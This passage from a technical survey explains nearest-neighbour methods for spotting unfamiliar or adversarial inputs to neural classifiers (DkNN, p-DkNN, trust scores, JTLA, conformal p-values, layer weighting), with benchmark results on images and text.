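A digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 may have many close neighbours of both classes. Its $r_k$ is small, correctly so because the image is familiar, but the predicted label could easily be wrong, and DkNN gives it low credibility. A detector based on distance alone is therefore a poor choice for a user who mainly wants to catch mistakes on ordinary inputs.

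An input whose nearest neighbours are close and share a label is usually ordinary. The exception is an unfamiliar input that the network represents like a familiar class, such as the A among the 4s. If its neighbours have the same labels and distances as those of a real 4, no score based only on labels and distances can tell the two apart.

Dziedzic and colleagues used artificial data to test how detectors handle points far from the training data. They trained a small network on points in a plane, drawn from three round clusters centred at (3, 3), (13, 3) and (5, 7). Each cluster had 1,000 training points and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The network had two hidden units and three output units, and it classified 98.8 per cent of points correctly. They set every detector to accept 96.5 per cent of ordinary points, then tested it on points scattered around (23, 3), far to the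 right of all the training data, and around (8, 3), in the gap between the clusters. They also tested the trust score, a ratio of distances to different classes. The table gives the percentage of points each method accepted.

| Method | Around (23, 3) | Around (8, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 100 | 91.5 |
| DkNN | 100 | 99.9 |
| Trust score | 4 | 0.5 |
| p-DkNN | 0 | 0 |

A remote point can have unanimous neighbours because the whole of one cluster can be closer to it than any point of the others. The point (23, 3) is 10 from the centre of the second cluster, about 18.4 from the third and 20 from the first. Nearly every point of a cluster lies within 4 of its centre, so the whole second cluster is closer than anything in the other two, and any $k$ up to about 1,000 would give a unanimous vote. Moving the point further right would not change this, because the region closest to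 an outer cluster has a boundary only on the side facing the other clusters. The vote becomes safer with distance from that boundary, just as a softmax probability does.

This calculation uses the original coordinates, whereas DkNN searched the network's own layers. A point's neighbours can differ between the two, as the results around (8, 3) suggest. That point is exactly 5 from all three centres, so one would expect mixed neighbours and low credibility, yet DkNN accepted 99.9 per cent of the points there. Dziedzic and colleagues do not explain this. A likely reason is that the hidden layer stretched the plane and moved the gap towards one of the clusters. The training data had no points in the gap, so training did not determine where the layer should map them.

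p-DkNN rejected the remote points because of an extra rule. It first compares the average distances to neighbours of different classes, and for points around (23, 3) this comparison clearly favoured the second cluster. The method then measures how far the input lies outside the convex hull of the predicted class, the smallest convex shape that contains all its examples, and rejects it beyond a set limit. This limit accounted for every rejection around (23, 3) and for 47 per cent of those around (8, 3). A user could add a similar limit to DkNN without changing how it counts labels.

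The experiment did not include $r_k$, and the normalised version would probably have failed in the original coordinates because normalisation keeps only a point's direction from the origin. The cluster centred at (13, 3) lies about 13 degrees from the horizontal axis, and its points' angles have a standard deviation of about 4.3 degrees. The point (23, 3) is at 7.4 degrees, well within the normal range, but plain Euclidean distance would easily reject it. Whether an input counts as far away therefore depends on the measure of distance, since the length of a representation can be misleading in an ImageNet network but is essential in this plane with three clusters.

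### Scores that use both labels and distances

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proposed the trust score to check whether a classifier's prediction agrees with the nearest training examples. If the classifier predicts the label $j$, the score is

$$T(x)=\frac{\text{distance to the nearest example of any other class}}{\text{distance to the nearest example of class } j}.$$

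The method first removes the most isolated examples of each class, so that one odd or mislabelled example can't determine the result. Without this filter, the score is the inverse of the nonconformity score that Proedrou and colleagues used in 2002, with $k=1$.

In the Gaussian experiment, an ordinary point might be 0.1 away from the nearest example of its own cluster and 6 from the nearest example of another, which gives a trust score of 60. For a point at (23, 3), the distances are about 7 and 15, so the score is about 2. As a point moves even further out, both distances grow by nearly the same amount, so the ratio approaches 1. A point midway between two clusters also has a ratio of 1, so a low trust score does not show whether an input is remote or ambiguous.

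Jiang and colleagues mainly studied classifiers' mistakes. They report that high trust scores identified correct predictions, and low scores identified incorrect ones, with higher precision than the classifier's own score. They also prove that, under mild assumptions about the data, a classifier with a high trust score on an input probably agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, the most accurate one possible for that data source.

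The trust score's success with remote points did not carry over to images. When Dziedzic and colleagues tested an SVHN network on CIFAR-10 photographs and a CIFAR-10 network on SVHN house numbers, DkNN clearly outperformed the trust score in both tests. One possible reason is that the trust score is a ratio of distances, so it does not depend on their scale. An image at distance 3 from the predicted class and 90 from the nearest other class has a trust score of 30, the same as an image at distances 0.1 and 3. If a network separates its classes widely, an unfamiliar image could be far from all of them and still have a high trust score, though nobody has checked whether this happened in those tests.

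Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance, without using labels. The usual estimate is the inverse of the average of $\ln(r_k/r_i)$ over the $k$ neighbours, where $r_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th neighbour. A remote point in the plane whose five nearest neighbours are at distances 7, 7.25, 7.5, 7.75 and 8 has an estimate of about 15, far above the plane's 2 dimensions, because it is almost equally far from all of them.

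### Giving a distance a conformal p-value

A raw distance of 0.8 means little on its own, but conformal prediction can rank it among the distances of known examples. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, show how to do this without a separate calibration set. Each of $N$ reference examples gets a score $\alpha_i$, its distance to the nearest other reference example. A new input gets a score $s$, its distance to the nearest reference example, and the p-value

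$$p(x)=\frac{1+|\{i:\alpha_i\ge s\}|}{N+1}.$$

The rank argument from the earlier proof requires all $N+1$ examples to be scored in the same way, so each reference example should also count the new input as a possible neighbour. This could shorten some of the distances $\alpha_i$. But the new input is at least $s$ away from every reference example, because $s$ is its smallest distance. A score that was at least $s$ therefore stays at least $s$, and the count in the formula does not change. The user can therefore compute all the $\alpha_i$ once, before any new input arrives.

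The guarantee depends on the kind of reference examples used. To warn of danger, Feldman and colleagues used states in which a robot's behaviour had become unsafe. Their system sounds an alarm when a new state is close enough to one of these, and the theorem limits the share of unsafe states it misses. In a simulation with obstacles unknown to the controller, a small drone had crashed in 52 per cent of its recorded flights. A warning system built from 25 crashes and some safe flights, with a permitted miss rate of 20 per cent, prevented all collisions in 50 test flights.

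For anomaly detection, the reference examples are ordinary inputs, and the detector flags a new input that is too far from them. If the user rejects inputs with a p-value of at most $\varepsilon$, the theorem limits the false alarm rate to $\varepsilon$. Feldman and colleagues also prove that the rate is at least $\varepsilon-2/(N+1)$ if the distance is symmetric and no two pairs of examples are the same distance apart. With 750 examples and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the rate is therefore between 4.7 and 5 per cent. DkNN has no such lower limit, because many of its whole-number scores are tied.

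The reference examples, like DkNN's calibration set, must not have been used to train the network, or too many ordinary inputs could fail the test. A user who wants to search the training set for neighbours can set the threshold by computing $r_k$ for separate calibration images. With 750 of these, rejecting every input whose $r_k$ is above the 714th smallest calibration value keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5 per cent. This threshold is Sun and colleagues' with a small correction for the new input.

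The same guarantee applies to scores that use labels. Feldman and colleagues subtract the distance to the nearest safe state from the distance to the nearest unsafe one, which raised fewer false alarms in the drone simulation than either distance alone. But a valid p-value does not make such a difference suitable for finding remote inputs. For the three clusters, the score would be the distance to the nearest example of the predicted class minus the distance to the nearest example of any other class. An ordinary point might score 0.1 − 6 = −5.9, and a point at (23, 3) about 7 − 15 = −8. The lower score would make the remote point look better supported than the ordinary one.

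Running two tests is safer because they would cover both remote inputs and inputs with mixed neighbours. A user could reject an input if either its credibility or the p-value of its distance is at most 0.025. Each test has a false alarm rate of at most 2.5 per cent, so the combined rate is at most 5 per cent, however closely the tests are related. However, each test then has a stricter threshold, so some inputs that one test would have caught at 0.05 will pass both.

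### Nearest-neighbour distance in recent benchmarks

Newer detectors have overtaken $r_k$ on large photographs. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, compared detectors on 44 ImageNet networks, using five collections of unfamiliar images. These are the average miss rates:

| Detector | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 52.7% |
| $r_k$ | 48.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 42.5% |
| ViM, which combines a representation with the network's outputs | 41.9% |
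| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% |

Mahalanobis++, which is ordinary Mahalanobis distance on normalised representations, had a lower miss rate than $r_k$ on all 44 networks. Müller and Hein found that the lengths of representations often vary greatly between classes, so a single covariance matrix fits them badly, and normalisation corrects much of this. For a ResNet-50 with contrastive training, normalisation cut the miss rate of Mahalanobis distance from 95.5 to 44.5 per cent, slightly below the 47.0 per cent of $r_k$. Some of the early advantage of $r_k$ over plain Mahalanobis distance may therefore have come from normalisation rather than from using individual neighbours. Normalisation can't explain all of that advantage, because the contrastive Mahalanobis method in the 2022 tests normalised its representations too.

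On small images, $r_k$ is still competitive. *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (2025) reports the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher anomaly score than a random ordinary one. The average was 92.2 per cent for $r_k$ and 91.9 per cent for ViM with CIFAR-10 networks, and 81.7 per cent for $r_k$ and 79.5 per cent for ViM with CIFAR-100 networks.

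Results also depend on how much the unfamiliar images resemble the training data. *RankOOD* (2025) reports that, with CIFAR-100 networks, $r_k$ missed 53.7 per cent of images from collections very different from the training data, such as digits and textures, while the softmax probability missed 58.7 per cent. On photographs more like the training data, $r_k$ missed 61.2 per cent and the softmax probability 54.8 per cent. This deficit came entirely from CIFAR-10, whose images look much like those of CIFAR-100 but show other classes. On the other collection of similar photographs, $r_k$ missed slightly fewer images than the softmax probability did.

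A better encoder can improve detection more than a better score. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) includes a nearest-neighbour detector that uses representations from DINOv2, a large network pretrained on images without labels. With ImageNet as the ordinary data and unfamiliar images from the same four sources that Sun and colleagues used, the detector's average miss rate was 28.3 per cent, compared with 54.7 per cent for Sun and colleagues' ResNet-50 with ordinary training. The two networks differ in architecture, size and training data, so the gain cannot be attributed to any one of these differences.

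A user also cannot pick an encoder by its accuracy. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) found that more accurate networks sometimes had higher miss rates than less accurate ones. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025) found that on OpenOOD, a standard set of benchmarks, no detector was best on all data sets and the results varied with the network that supplied the representations.

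The hardest recent test uses mistakes in ImageNet itself. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, collected 655 images from the ImageNet validation set that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, with the original label "electric ray". They tested 21 detectors on eight networks. The miss rates for four of the networks, in per cent, were:

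| Network | Softmax probability | $r_k$ | Best of 21 detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 85.8 | 91.5 | 80.2 |
| EVA02-L | 70.5 | 75.3 | 65.0 |
| DINOv2 | 79.1 | 76.0 | 68.7 |
| DINOv3 | 80.2 | 84.0 | 64.4 |

On every network except DINOv2, seven of the eight, $r_k$ missed more images than the softmax probability did. Some of these gaps are too small to mean much, since the sampling error for a single figure is just under 4 percentage points. But $r_k$ missed at least three quarters of the images on every network, including the two whose large-scale pretraining had helped so much on easier collections. An unlisted fish can lie among the listed ones, and a threshold that accepts 95 per cent of ordinary photographs then also accepts it.

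Class labels seem to contain some useful information in these cases. Cosine similarity to the average representation of each class, which requires labels, had a lower miss rate than $r_k$ on all eight networks. On DINOv3 the rates were 67.5 and 84.0 per cent. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of labels, because averaging also smooths out the peculiarities of individual training images. An unlisted fish could also have close neighbours from several listed species, and DkNN would then give it low credibility even though $r_k$ is small. Neither Rozumnyi and colleagues nor Müller and Hein tested DkNN, so it is unknown how often this happens.

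## What each layer contributes and how layers are combined

An unlisted fish might have neighbours of several species at one layer and of a single species at the next. A user can't tell from credibility alone at which layer the neighbours' species differ, and has to look at each layer's neighbours separately.

### Neighbour labels from the first layer to the last

Papernot and McDaniel counted how many different labels occurred among an image's 75 nearest training images at each layer of their traffic-sign network. The number fell from the first layer to the last, as it does in the worked example with 3s, 5s and 6s, where the four layers have 3, 3, 2 and 1 different labels. Adversarial images followed the same trend but had more labels among their neighbours than ordinary images did in the early layers.

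The number of different labels among the neighbours is a crude measure. It is two whether 74 neighbours are stop signs and one is a speed limit sign, or the neighbours split almost evenly between the two classes. It also stays at one if all 75 neighbours change from one class to another between two layers. Papernot and McDaniel therefore also counted the neighbours whose label matched the network's prediction. This count was lower for adversarial images than for ordinary ones, especially after the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change to an image that flips the network's label.

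A change this small leaves the early representations close to where they were, so the neighbours there still have the original label and can outvote those at the last layers. On traffic signs altered by this attack, the network's label was right 3.0 per cent of the time and DkNN's 74.5 per cent. DkNN helped much less against the basic iterative method, which alters the image in 20 small steps. The network was right on 6.5 per cent of these images and DkNN on 13.6 per cent.

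### Mistakes without a change of class

Papernot and McDaniel argue that if a network misclassifies an input, one of its layers must have moved the input's representation from the correct class to a wrong one, because the input is itself a representation and belongs to the correct class by definition.

The argument is right about the input's true label, but DkNN uses only the labels of the input's neighbours, which can differ from the true label from the start. A 4 with a closed top may have mostly 9s as its nearest neighbours in pixels and at every layer. The network then classifies it as a 9, and the neighbours show no change from layer to layer. The neighbours' labels can also change when the prediction is correct. If the image in the worked example really is a 5, its neighbours went from mostly 6s to all 5s because the later layers corrected for a superficial resemblance.

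A change of class is therefore a reason to look at an image more closely, but its absence does not show that the prediction is right. How strong a reason a change is depends on how often it occurs among ordinary mistakes and among correct predictions. Papernot and McDaniel compared ordinary images with adversarial ones and reported neither rate.

Layers can agree on a class even when the input belongs to none of the training classes. Dziedzic and colleagues tried a rule that keeps a class only if it makes up at least a tenth of the neighbours at every layer, and rejects an image unless exactly one class remains. The rule rejected 0.4 per cent of MNIST digits but only 44 per cent of NotMNIST letters, so for more than half of the letters, exactly one digit class met the threshold at every layer.

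### How much the classes overlap at each layer

Neighbours' labels are informative at a layer only if examples of the same class lie close together there. *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss* measures how far a layer falls short of this, which Frosst, Papernot and Hinton call the entanglement of the classes. For a batch of $b$ examples with representations $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, the soft nearest neighbour loss is

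$$-\frac1b\sum_{i=1}^{b}\ln\frac{\sum_{j\neq i,\;y_j=y_i}e^{-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/T}}{\sum_{j\neq i}e^{-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/T}}.$$

The fraction is the probability of picking an example of the same class when closer examples are more likely to be picked. Card and colleagues trained their classifier on a weighted vote of the same form. The loss is near 0 when every example lies much closer to its own class than to the others. A class may still form several separate clusters, since each example only needs some close neighbours with its label.

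The temperature $T$ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. Suppose an example has one neighbour of its own class at a squared distance of 1 and one of another class at 2. With $T=1$, the fraction is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. With $T=100$, the two weights are almost equal, so the fraction is 0.50 and the loss is 0.69. To avoid choosing $T$ arbitrarily, Frosst and colleagues usually search for the value that gives the lowest loss.

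In a ResNet with four blocks of layers trained on CIFAR-10, entanglement, as measured by this loss, stayed level or rose throughout training in the first three blocks. It fell at first in the last block, but then rose again in every layer except the final one. The network apparently uses most of its layers to compute features that several classes share, such as wheels or fur, and separates the classes only at the end. On MNIST, entanglement fell at every layer, probably because digits are easier to tell apart by their pixels.

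*End-to-End Training Induces Information Bottleneck through Layer-Role Differentiation* (2024) links entanglement to a measure of statistical dependence between a layer's representations and the labels. When classes are equally common, its main theorem implies that lowering this dependence helps raise the soft nearest neighbour loss. So a middle layer that carries little information about the label will tend to have neighbours from mixed classes, even in a network that classifies well.

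Entanglement does not have to fall from each layer to the next. Frosst and colleagues report these values for two MNIST networks with the same structure, one of which learned from adversarial examples instead of ordinary digits:

| Layer | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 1.39 | 2.21 |
| Second convolutional | 0.75 | 1.97 |
| Fully connected | 1.75 | 0.46 |
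| Last | 0.13 | 0.21 |

The convolutional layers of the second network have losses close to 2.4, which is about what picking neighbours at random from a batch of 128 digits would give. This suggests that they hardly separate the classes. However, all these losses were calculated at a temperature of 100, and a layer whose representations lie close together compared with that temperature would have a loss near 2.4 even if its classes were perfectly separate. Some of the differences in loss may therefore only reflect the scale of the representations.

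Another disadvantage of middle layers is that their intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the representations vary, can be high. In *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, Raghuram and colleagues estimated that for a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 it rose from 25 for the pixels to 59 in the middle of the network, then fell to 8 at the last layer. When this dimension is high, near and far examples tend to be at similar distances, so small differences determine which ones are nearest.

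### Training for more overlap

Frosst and colleagues rewarded the network for entangling the classes, or mixing them together, in its hidden layers, while the usual training error still forced the last layer to separate them. This is the opposite of separating the classes at every layer, which one might expect to help DkNN. With the reward, average accuracy over four runs rose from 98.8 to 99.2 per cent on MNIST and from 90.3 to 91.1 per cent on FashionMNIST. On CIFAR-10, over 100 runs, it rose from 89.7 to 89.9 per cent. An automatic search over 64 training runs, which could reward or penalise entanglement, also settled on a strong reward.

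They then computed DkNN's credibility on adversarial images with changes of many sizes. As the changes grew, both accuracy and mean credibility fell, and the two were more closely correlated for the entangled networks than for the ordinary ones. This was also true when the attack used a different network to create the images. Their explanation is that a network with tight class clusters has to place even a strange input in or near one of them. If the hidden layers instead group images by features that classes share, a strange input may have fewer neighbours of the predicted class than ordinary images do.

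This is limited evidence for better detection. Each point in the comparison is an average over many images, so it doesn't show whether credibility separates right from wrong predictions at a given size of change. The largest changes, up to half of a pixel's range, are also easy to see. Frosst and colleagues do not claim that their networks resist attacks, and they report no false alarm rates.

### What equal votes assume

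DkNN gives every layer the same number of votes, but some layers influence credibility more than others. The layers whose counts vary most between ordinary images largely determine how an image's total ranks among the calibration scores. These are usually the early layers, where the classes overlap.

Suppose DkNN uses only the first and last layers of a network, with $k=75$ and 99 calibration images. At the first layer, the number of neighbours with a different label is spread evenly between 10 and 60. At the last layer, it is 0 for 97 of the images, and 5 and 12 for the other two. A new image has 30 such neighbours at the first layer, which is normal, and 20 at the last layer, which is more than any calibration image has there. Its total is 50, and about a fifth of the calibration images reach that total from the first layer alone, so the new image's credibility is about 0.2. A p-value from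 the last layer alone would be 1/100.

Adding the counts works better when an input is slightly unusual at many layers and not very unusual at any. It is also simple to calibrate, because DkNN ranks the total only once. The rank argument covers that total however closely the layers depend on one another. A user could give the layers different weights $w_\lambda$ and keep the guarantee:

$$\alpha_w(x,j)=\sum_{\lambda=1}^{l}w_\lambda\left|\{i\in\Omega_\lambda(x):i\neq j\}\right|.$$

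As with $k$, the user has to choose the weights without looking at the calibration images.

### Comparing each layer with its usual counts

JTLA, a detector by Raghuram and colleagues, takes into account that neighbours with mixed labels are normal at some layers and rare at others. It starts from the label $c$ that the network predicts for the input.

1. For each layer, it estimates from labelled images that the network assigned to class $c$ what share $\pi_i$ of their neighbours usually has each label $i$.
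2. It counts the input's neighbours with each label, $k_1,\dots,k_m$, and measures how far they depart from the usual shares:

   $$t=\sum_{i=1}^{m}k_i\ln\frac{k_i}{k\,\pi_i}.$$

3. It turns $t$ into a p-value, the share of ordinary images with the same predicted class for which $t$ is at least as high at that layer.
4. It adds up the logarithms of the layers' p-values, following a method by the statistician R. A. Fisher. A very low sum means that the input is suspicious, and the user sets the threshold so that few ordinary images fall below it.

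In the worked example the predicted label is 5. Suppose the first-layer neighbours of images that the network labels as 5s are usually 20 per cent 3s, 50 per cent 5s and 30 per cent 6s. The new image has one 3, one 5 and three 6s at that layer, which gives $t=1.16$. At the last layer, the usual shares might be 2 per cent 3s, 96 per cent 5s and 2 per cent 6s. If the new image had four 5s and one 6 there, $t$ would be 1.57. JTLA would therefore measure a larger departure from the usual shares at the last layer, where one neighbour is not a 5, than at the first, where four are not. DkNN would add 1 to its score for the last layer and 4 for the first.

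JTLA also takes into account which wrong labels appear among the neighbours. If 4s often have 9s among their neighbours, a few 9s are not suspicious, but the same number of 0s would be. Raghuram and colleagues describe DkNN's count as the special case that only distinguishes the predicted class from all others.

A drawback is that $t$ also rises when an input has more support than usual. If all five neighbours at the first layer of the example were 5s, $t$ would be 3.47, three times the value for the image with mostly 6s. The p-value in step 3 reduces this effect if many ordinary images also have unanimous neighbours, but a user might not want unusually strong support to raise an alarm at all.

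JTLA beat DkNN at detecting unfamiliar images on three pairs of data sets. Its way of combining layers may not be the reason, because Raghuram and colleagues also compressed its representations before the neighbour search. They chose the compressed size that made a nearest-neighbour classifier most accurate, and left DkNN's representations as they were. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance did better than both, but its training included examples of unfamiliar images.

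JTLA's advantage over DkNN also did not hold in every test. Dziedzic and colleagues, who call JTLA ReBeL, found that DkNN was clearly better for a network trained on SVHN, a case the original tests on unfamiliar images had not included. Like DkNN, JTLA does not account for how far an input is from the training data. In the same group's test with three clusters of points, JTLA accepted 97.5 per cent of the points far outside the training data.

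### Comparing distances between classes

p-DkNN, the successor that Dziedzic and colleagues propose, uses the neighbours' labels to sort their distances into classes. In its full form it works as follows.

1. At each layer, it finds the nearest examples in a separate labelled set and groups their distances by class.
2. An analysis of variance tests whether the average distance differs between any of the classes. If it does, a t-test for each pair of classes checks whether one is closer to the input than the other.
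3. It adjusts the p-values for the large number of tests.
4. For each pair of classes, it averages the p-values over the layers and doubles the result. It then averages over the rival classes and doubles again, which leaves one p-value per class.
5. If the lowest p-value is below a threshold, it predicts the class with the largest average difference in distance, measured relative to the spread of the distances. Otherwise it rejects the input.
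6. It also rejects an input that lies too far outside the region of the predicted class.

A low p-value is evidence for a class in p-DkNN but against it in DkNN, because p-DkNN starts from the assumption that no class is closer than the others. p-DkNN therefore rejects inputs by default, and its threshold does not limit the false alarm rate. The threshold also doesn't limit how many unfamiliar inputs pass, because these can be genuinely closer to one class than to the others.

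The t-tests are also questionable because they treat the distances as independent samples from each class, even though the method selects the neighbours for their small distances. Averaging the p-values across layers cannot correct one that is wrong at a single layer.

### Combining p-values that depend on each other

Fisher's method sums the logarithms of the layers' p-values. If the layers were independent, this sum would have a known distribution, which would give a combined p-value. But each layer computes its output from the one before, so an image that is unusual at one layer is likely to be unusual at the next, and reading the result as a p-value is misleading. The table compares Fisher's method with three other rules for four layers. A low value means that the input looks unusual.

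| p-values at the four layers | Fisher | Twice the mean | Harmonic mean | Four times the smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.001, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.039 | 1 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

The low value from Fisher's method is correct for the first row if the four layers are independent, because four such results rarely occur together. If the layers are exact copies of one another, they amount to a single test and the correct combined value is 0.05. Fisher's method with a threshold of 0.05 would then reject about 14 per cent of ordinary inputs.

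Twice the mean is valid whatever the dependence, a result that Dziedzic and colleagues take from Vovk and Wang. The proof is short. For an error level $\varepsilon$, let

$$g(p)=\max\left(0,\;2-\frac{2p}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

If a p-value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected value of $g$ is the area under its graph, a triangle with height 2 and base $\varepsilon$, which is $\varepsilon$. The average of $g$ over the layers therefore also has expected value $\varepsilon$. Because $g$ is convex, this average is at least as large as $g$ of the mean p-value, which is at least 1 when twice the mean is at most $\varepsilon$. Since the average is never negative, it reaches 1 with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Twice the mean is therefore at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $\varepsilon$, however the layers are related.

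Doubling the mean is necessary. Suppose two layers have equal p-values, except that whenever the first is some value $u$ below 0.1, the second is $0.1-u$. Each p-value is still spread evenly between 0 and 1, but their mean is exactly 0.05 in 10% of cases. A valid p-value is 0.05 or lower in at most 5% of cases.

The second row of the table shows that averaging lets three unremarkable layers hide one very unusual layer. In p-DkNN, where a low value means support for a class, averaging makes the method reject too often. Suppose the p-values for the class 5 at four layers are 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.001. The last value clearly supports 5, but twice the mean is 0.40, so p-DkNN would reject the image.

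Weights can prevent this. For weights that add up to 1, the rule multiplies the weighted average by 2 or by one over the largest weight, whichever is smaller. With weights of 0.02 for the first three layers and 0.94 for the last, the result for the same image is 0.018. Dziedzic and colleagues used these weights on MNIST, but they acknowledge that their main experiments did not strictly follow the rule. They also divided the weighted sum by the number of layers, which would turn 0.018 into 0.0045. This does not change the order of the images, so their comparisons at equal acceptance rates remain valid, but the results are no longer valid p-values. On MNIST, the threshold that accepted 95.6 per cent of digits was 0.0019.

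A user who has calibration images can avoid this problem by treating the combined value as a score and ranking it against the scores of those images. JTLA does nearly this by setting its threshold from the scores of ordinary images. Fisher's assumption of independence then affects how well the score picks out unusual inputs, but hardly affects the false alarm rate. For the full conformal guarantee, the layers' p-values should come from one set of images and the ranking from another.

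### Several layers or one

Raghuram and colleagues tested most directly whether several layers are better than one, by running JTLA with different numbers of layers. They used projected gradient descent, limited to changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range, and the Carlini–Wagner attack. The table gives the average precision in per cent.

| Layers | SVHN, gradient descent | SVHN, Carlini–Wagner | CIFAR-10, gradient descent | CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner |
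|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last only | 63.5 | 91.4 | 74.0 | 96.6 |
| Last two | 64.4 | 92.1 | 74.1 | 96.9 |
| Last three | 68.5 | 93.9 | 74.7 | 96.6 |
| All | 73.8 | 96.3 | 77.1 | 96.6 |

The earlier layers clearly helped on SVHN. On CIFAR-10, they added three points against one attack and nothing against the other. Raghuram and colleagues point out that the Carlini–Wagner attack works directly on the last layer, so its traces should be easy to find there. They also tested all pairs of layers jointly, which made almost no difference. On these images, Fisher's method did slightly better than the harmonic mean, although the harmonic mean handles dependence better.

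All these images were adversarial, and the attacks were not designed to evade the detector. An attack that changes the predicted label but barely changes the early layers makes the early and later layers disagree, which comparing several layers can reveal. Images of letters, or of fish outside the training classes, have no original class that could remain visible in the early layers. Raghuram and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with unfamiliar images or test a middle layer alone.

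p-DkNN's settings suggest that the early layers contribute little outside such attacks. On all four of the main data sets, Dziedzic and colleagues gave the last layer most of the weight:

| Data set | Weights from first layer to last |
|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.94 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 |
| SVHN | 0.05, 0.07, 0.07, 0.81 |
| GTSRB | 0.05, 0.05, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 |

A strict version of p-DkNN, with all its tests and corrections, could reject 10 per cent of ordinary MNIST digits. Dziedzic and colleagues therefore loosened the procedure, and found that heavier weights on the deeper layers gave a good balance. They based this weighting on the finding that classes overlap at every layer but the last. For the deeper ResNet-34, they found it better to spread the larger weights over several of the final layers.

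Even so, p-DkNN was not consistently better than DkNN, which uses equal votes. In the earlier comparison, p-DkNN accepted fewer unfamiliar or rotated images in seven of the twelve tests and more in the other five. The two methods also use distances differently, so these results do not isolate the effect of the weights.

Using a single layer, as in *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers*, would take much less storage and search time, but it is hard to decide which layer to use. Labelled images make it easy to find the layer where the neighbours' vote is most accurate, but this will usually be a late layer, where the network may have discarded the information that distinguishes unfamiliar inputs. A layer chosen because it best detects one collection of unfamiliar images may not work for other kinds.

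A user who cannot decide between layers can compute a separate credibility for each one and reject an input if any of them is too low. Each threshold then has to be stricter, as it does when credibility is combined with a distance test. With four layers, a threshold of 0.0125 per layer keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5 per cent. With the corrected p-value, this threshold requires at least 79 calibration images.

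## Text classifiers, pretrained transformers and field use

A neighbour search needs representations of a fixed length. Image networks normally produce these, but sentences vary in length, so a text classifier has to reduce each one to a fixed-length vector. Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) applied DkNN to two kinds of text network in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*. An LSTM reads a sentence word by word and updates a hidden state, and they used the final state of each LSTM layer. A convolutional network computes the same features at every position, and they kept the largest value of each feature across positions.

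They searched for the 75 nearest training sentences at each layer. Their score, conformity, is the percentage of all these neighbours that belong to the predicted class. This is the same vote as in DkNN, but without the comparison with a calibration set. They labelled each training sentence with the network's own prediction, whereas the original method uses the recorded label. Conformity therefore measures agreement with the network's predictions on the training data, and a wrong recorded label has no effect unless the network learned it.

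As with images, the vote hardly changed accuracy (in per cent):

| Task | LSTM, softmax | LSTM, DkNN | Convolutional, softmax | Convolutional, DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST) | 86.7 | 86.6 | 85.7 | 85.8 |
| Sentiment of customer reviews (CR) | 82.7 | 82.5 | 83.3 | 83.4 |
| Topic of a question (TREC) | 91.5 | 91.3 | 92.8 | 92.4 |
| Polarity of opinions (MPQA) | 88.9 | 88.6 | 89.1 | 88.7 |
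| Subjective or objective (SUBJ) | 94.8 | 94.9 | 93.5 | 93.1 |

In a sixth task, SNLI, the network has to decide whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The LSTM scored 81.2 per cent with softmax and 81.0 per cent with DkNN.

### Finding the words that matter

Wallace and colleagues used conformity mainly to explain predictions. For each word, their program runs the sentence without that word through the network and takes the drop in conformity for the predicted class as the word's importance. Suppose 360 of a review's 375 neighbours are positive, a conformity of 0.96. If removing "charismatic" leaves 270 positive neighbours, conformity drops to 0.72 and the word's importance is 0.24.

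The usual version of this method tracks the softmax probability instead. On SST, where a test sentence has about 20 words, the softmax version assigned more than 5% of the total importance to an average of 5.8 words per sentence, compared with 3.7 for the conformity version. Wallace and colleagues judge the conformity version's shorter lists of important words closer to what a person would pick out. The lists can also be too short. If a review praises a film in four ways, removing any one of them leaves the neighbours positive, so no word gets much importance.

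In another test they took positive reviews containing "great", replaced it with a word such as "wonderful", and put "terribly" in front. They then ranked the words in each of the 66 resulting sentences from most negative to most positive, using either softmax or conformity. "Terribly" had an average rank of 1.7 with softmax, so it usually counted as the most negative word, and 7.9 with conformity. They take this as evidence that conformity reflects the word's meaning in context.

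That may be too generous. If the softmax probability does rise when "terribly" is removed, the softmax version describes the network's output correctly, however odd the result looks to a reader. Conformity can miss such an effect because it stays at 100 per cent until some neighbour changes class. It measures which words affect the support among the training examples, not which words change the softmax output.

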